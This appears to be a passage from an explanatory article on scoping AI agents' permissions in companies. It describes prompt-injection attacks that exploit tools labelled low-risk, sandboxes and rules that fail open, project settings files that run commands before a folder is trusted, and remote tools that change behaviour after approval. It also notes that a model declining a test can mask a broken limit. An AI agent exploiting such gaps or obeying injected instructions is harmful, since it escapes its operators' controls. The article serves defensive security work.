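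Most of the remaining successful attacks used the same instruction, to visit a certain website. The tool for opening web pages was labelled low-risk, so no model had to approve the visit. This attack worked in about half of the 21 Slack tasks. When Betser and colleagues labelled every tool high-risk, the agent completed far fewer tasks, and when they labelled every tool low-risk, attacks succeeded much more often. Someone who knows the company's data therefore has to check the labels. A tool that reads medical records, for example, shouldn't be labelled low-risk even though it can't change them.

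### Combining the three

All three systems still depend on people. A user must approve permissions in MiniScope and check the task in PAuth, and someone must set sensible labels in AgenTRIM. Software is therefore unlikely to take over setting the limits completely, but it can narrow what an administrator has allowed.

Noyan proposes combining three limits in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. The agent's role sets the most it can do, a classifier selects the permissions the current task needs, and a policy forbids dangerous combinations of permissions. If an attacker fools the classifier, the agent still can't exceed its role. The ban on combinations covers a gap in ordinary permission reviews. Parisel explains that one agent may be able to write to a file that a second agent reads, and so influence how the second agent uses its own permissions.

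The shop's refund rule already works partly like this. An administrator set the $50 limit, and the harness fills in the order number. The harness could also lower the limit to the price of the item. If the broken mug cost $32, the agent could refund at most $32 for it. An employee could lower the limit further for one task, but only the administrator could raise it.

### How companies grant access in practice

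According to Noyan, companies typically set up an agent with a fixed set of credentials and every tool its role might need. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that companies are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their identity and authorization systems.

Some studies have measured excess access in the software itself. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are add-ons that give agents new abilities, and found that 6,590 (nearly 10%) could take actions beyond what the user's task required. Zhu and colleagues found six real connectors between AI assistants and online services that requested more permissions than they needed.

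*The Perils of Agency* (2026) looked at how developers of agents deal with risk. Reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy and tool use that made their products agents. The developers also lacked well-established controls and mature methods for assessing risks.

None of this shows what share of companies give their agents too much access. The industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite measured record-keeping, not permissions. A useful survey would directly check which permissions agents hold and which they use, because managers answering a questionnaire may not know either.

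### Rules that fail to apply

GitLab runs its agents' jobs in a sandbox based on Anthropic's software. If the sandbox is missing or can't start, the job runs without it and logs a warning. The administrator's network rules then have no effect, because they are enforced by the sandbox. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a setting that makes the job fail instead. An administrator or group owner has to turn it on, and individual projects can't turn it off.

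Even this setting doesn't guarantee isolation. It checks that a command with the sandbox's name exists, but if a project supplies its own software image or setup script, that image or script determines which program the command runs. A firewall on the machine that runs the jobs would still limit their network access.

Other products handle the same failure differently. Devin, a coding agent, refuses to start if its sandbox is unavailable. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a default that lets the agent ask the user for permission to run an incompatible command outside the sandbox. In the same product, an empty list of allowed websites permits every website not on a separate blocklist, so an administrator who empties the list to cut off network access would instead expand it.

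A product can also fail closed in one situation and open in another. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent gets no tools if a persistent error prevents the system from working out its rules, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. But the agent may always use a tool that has no rule, so each new tool is unrestricted until somebody notices it and writes one.

A mistake in a settings file can have the same effect as a missing rule. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for the settings that companies use to control its Copilot coding assistant. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post by the consultancy Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A validator finds errors in the file, but it can't show that a running agent has loaded the rules. Convective recommends starting a new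 session after every change and checking which rules the agent received.

A Claude Code project can include a settings file with commands that run automatically. Claude Code used to read this file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could run the stranger's commands before answering. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. It changed Claude Code to read and run a project's settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

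Trusting a project once may not be enough, because its settings can change. GitLab's *Security considerations* warns that anyone who can edit a project's agent configuration can affect every user who later starts a job there. The configuration's setup commands run outside the sandbox with that user's credentials. A company should review changes to the configuration at least as carefully as changes to its code.

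An MCP server can also change what a tool does without changing the tool's definition, so comparing the definition with the approved copy won't reveal the change. A company can prevent this in tools it runs on its own computers by keeping the same version, but Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time. The company therefore has to keep testing remote tools after approving them, and it should limit what they can reach in case the tests miss something.

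### Checks a company can run

The most direct check is to attempt what the rules forbid. Convective suggests having the agent try to read a blocked folder, contact a blocked website and use a credential it shouldn't have, with a script that repeats the attempts after every change. It also helps to send the same requests without the model, as the shop's harness can do for blocked addresses before each run, because a model might decline to try, which would look like a working limit. The script should include a few permitted requests too, because if the network is down, every forbidden request fails whether or not the limits work.

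Microsoft asks its reviewers whether an agent could get around a control by using another tool to achieve the same effect. To find these other routes, reviewers should start from the effect they want to prevent. The shop limits how its agent hides product listings, but the agent might also take a product off sale by setting its stock to zero or its price to $10,000. If the agent can do either, the limit on hiding listings does very little to keep products on sale.

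Permissions also accumulate. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each action correctly from removing access after it has been used. A system that authorizes every action correctly can still leave the agent with permissions from last month's tasks. MiniScope's session permissions expire automatically, but its permanent ones stay until the user revokes them.

Removing everything that looks unused can cause trouble, however. Suppose the shop's agent needs to restore an earlier release of the code about twice a year, at random times. The chance that it doesn't use this permission in a given 90-day period is about 61%:

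*e*^(−2 × 90/365) ≈ 0.61

A rule that removed permissions after 90 days without use would often remove this permission before the night it was needed. Instead, the shop can have an engineer review rarely used permissions every three months, confirm the ones still needed, and let the rest expire.

For the shop's agent, the checks could look like this:

| Check | What the shop does | Correct result |
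|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls | In the staging shop, requests a $51 refund on the right order and a $5 refund on the wrong one; tries to open a blocked website | The harness or proxy refuses each request and records it |
| Permitted calls | Requests a $5 refund on the right order; downloads a package | Both succeed |
| Sandbox failure | Prevents the microVM from starting | The task doesn't begin |
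| Missing evidence | Turns off monitoring in the staging shop and asks for a restart | The request waits for a person |
| Other routes | Lists every way to take a product off sale | The same limit applies to each |
| Unused access | Reviews permissions every three months | An engineer confirms them or they expire |
| Tool changes | Compares every tool's definition with the approved copy | The harness blocks a changed tool until someone reviews it |

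The harness can run the first four checks automatically after each change to the rules or software. Someone who knows the shop has to search for other routes, and repeat the search whenever the agent gets a new tool.

The shop should compare the results with records that the agent can't alter. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber advises against using an agent's own account as evidence of what it did. Zack Korman of the AI security company Embroidery says that logs aren't enough, since OpenAI had them and still missed its agents' activity. The shop can also measure how long its staff take to notice a forbidden request by making one without warning them.

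### Official guidance and what is binding

NIST, the US standards institute, has a project on identity and authorization for AI agents. One question is whether an agent should have its own identity or use its user's, and Anthropic expects the answer to be a mixture. Anthropic also refers companies to guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber agency and including CISA in the United States and the NCSC in the UK. In December 2025, the US and Australian agencies and their partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, which controls physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. The principles call for human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

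All of this is advice. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also advice unless a contract requires a company to follow it. Such documents can help a company assign responsibilities and choose controls, but the shop can't use them to determine whether its refund limit should be $50 or whether its sandbox started this morning.

Existing laws bind companies that use agents. Daniel Card of the consultancy Xservus warns in ITPro's article that an agent connected to a company's systems could cause the company to break laws and regulations. Evgeny Zaretskov, the security chief of the software company SOFTSWISS, says the company remains accountable because it chose the agent, connected it and decided what authority to give it. If the shop's agent leaks customers' addresses, the shop is accountable for the leak, even if a supplier's default rule allowed it.
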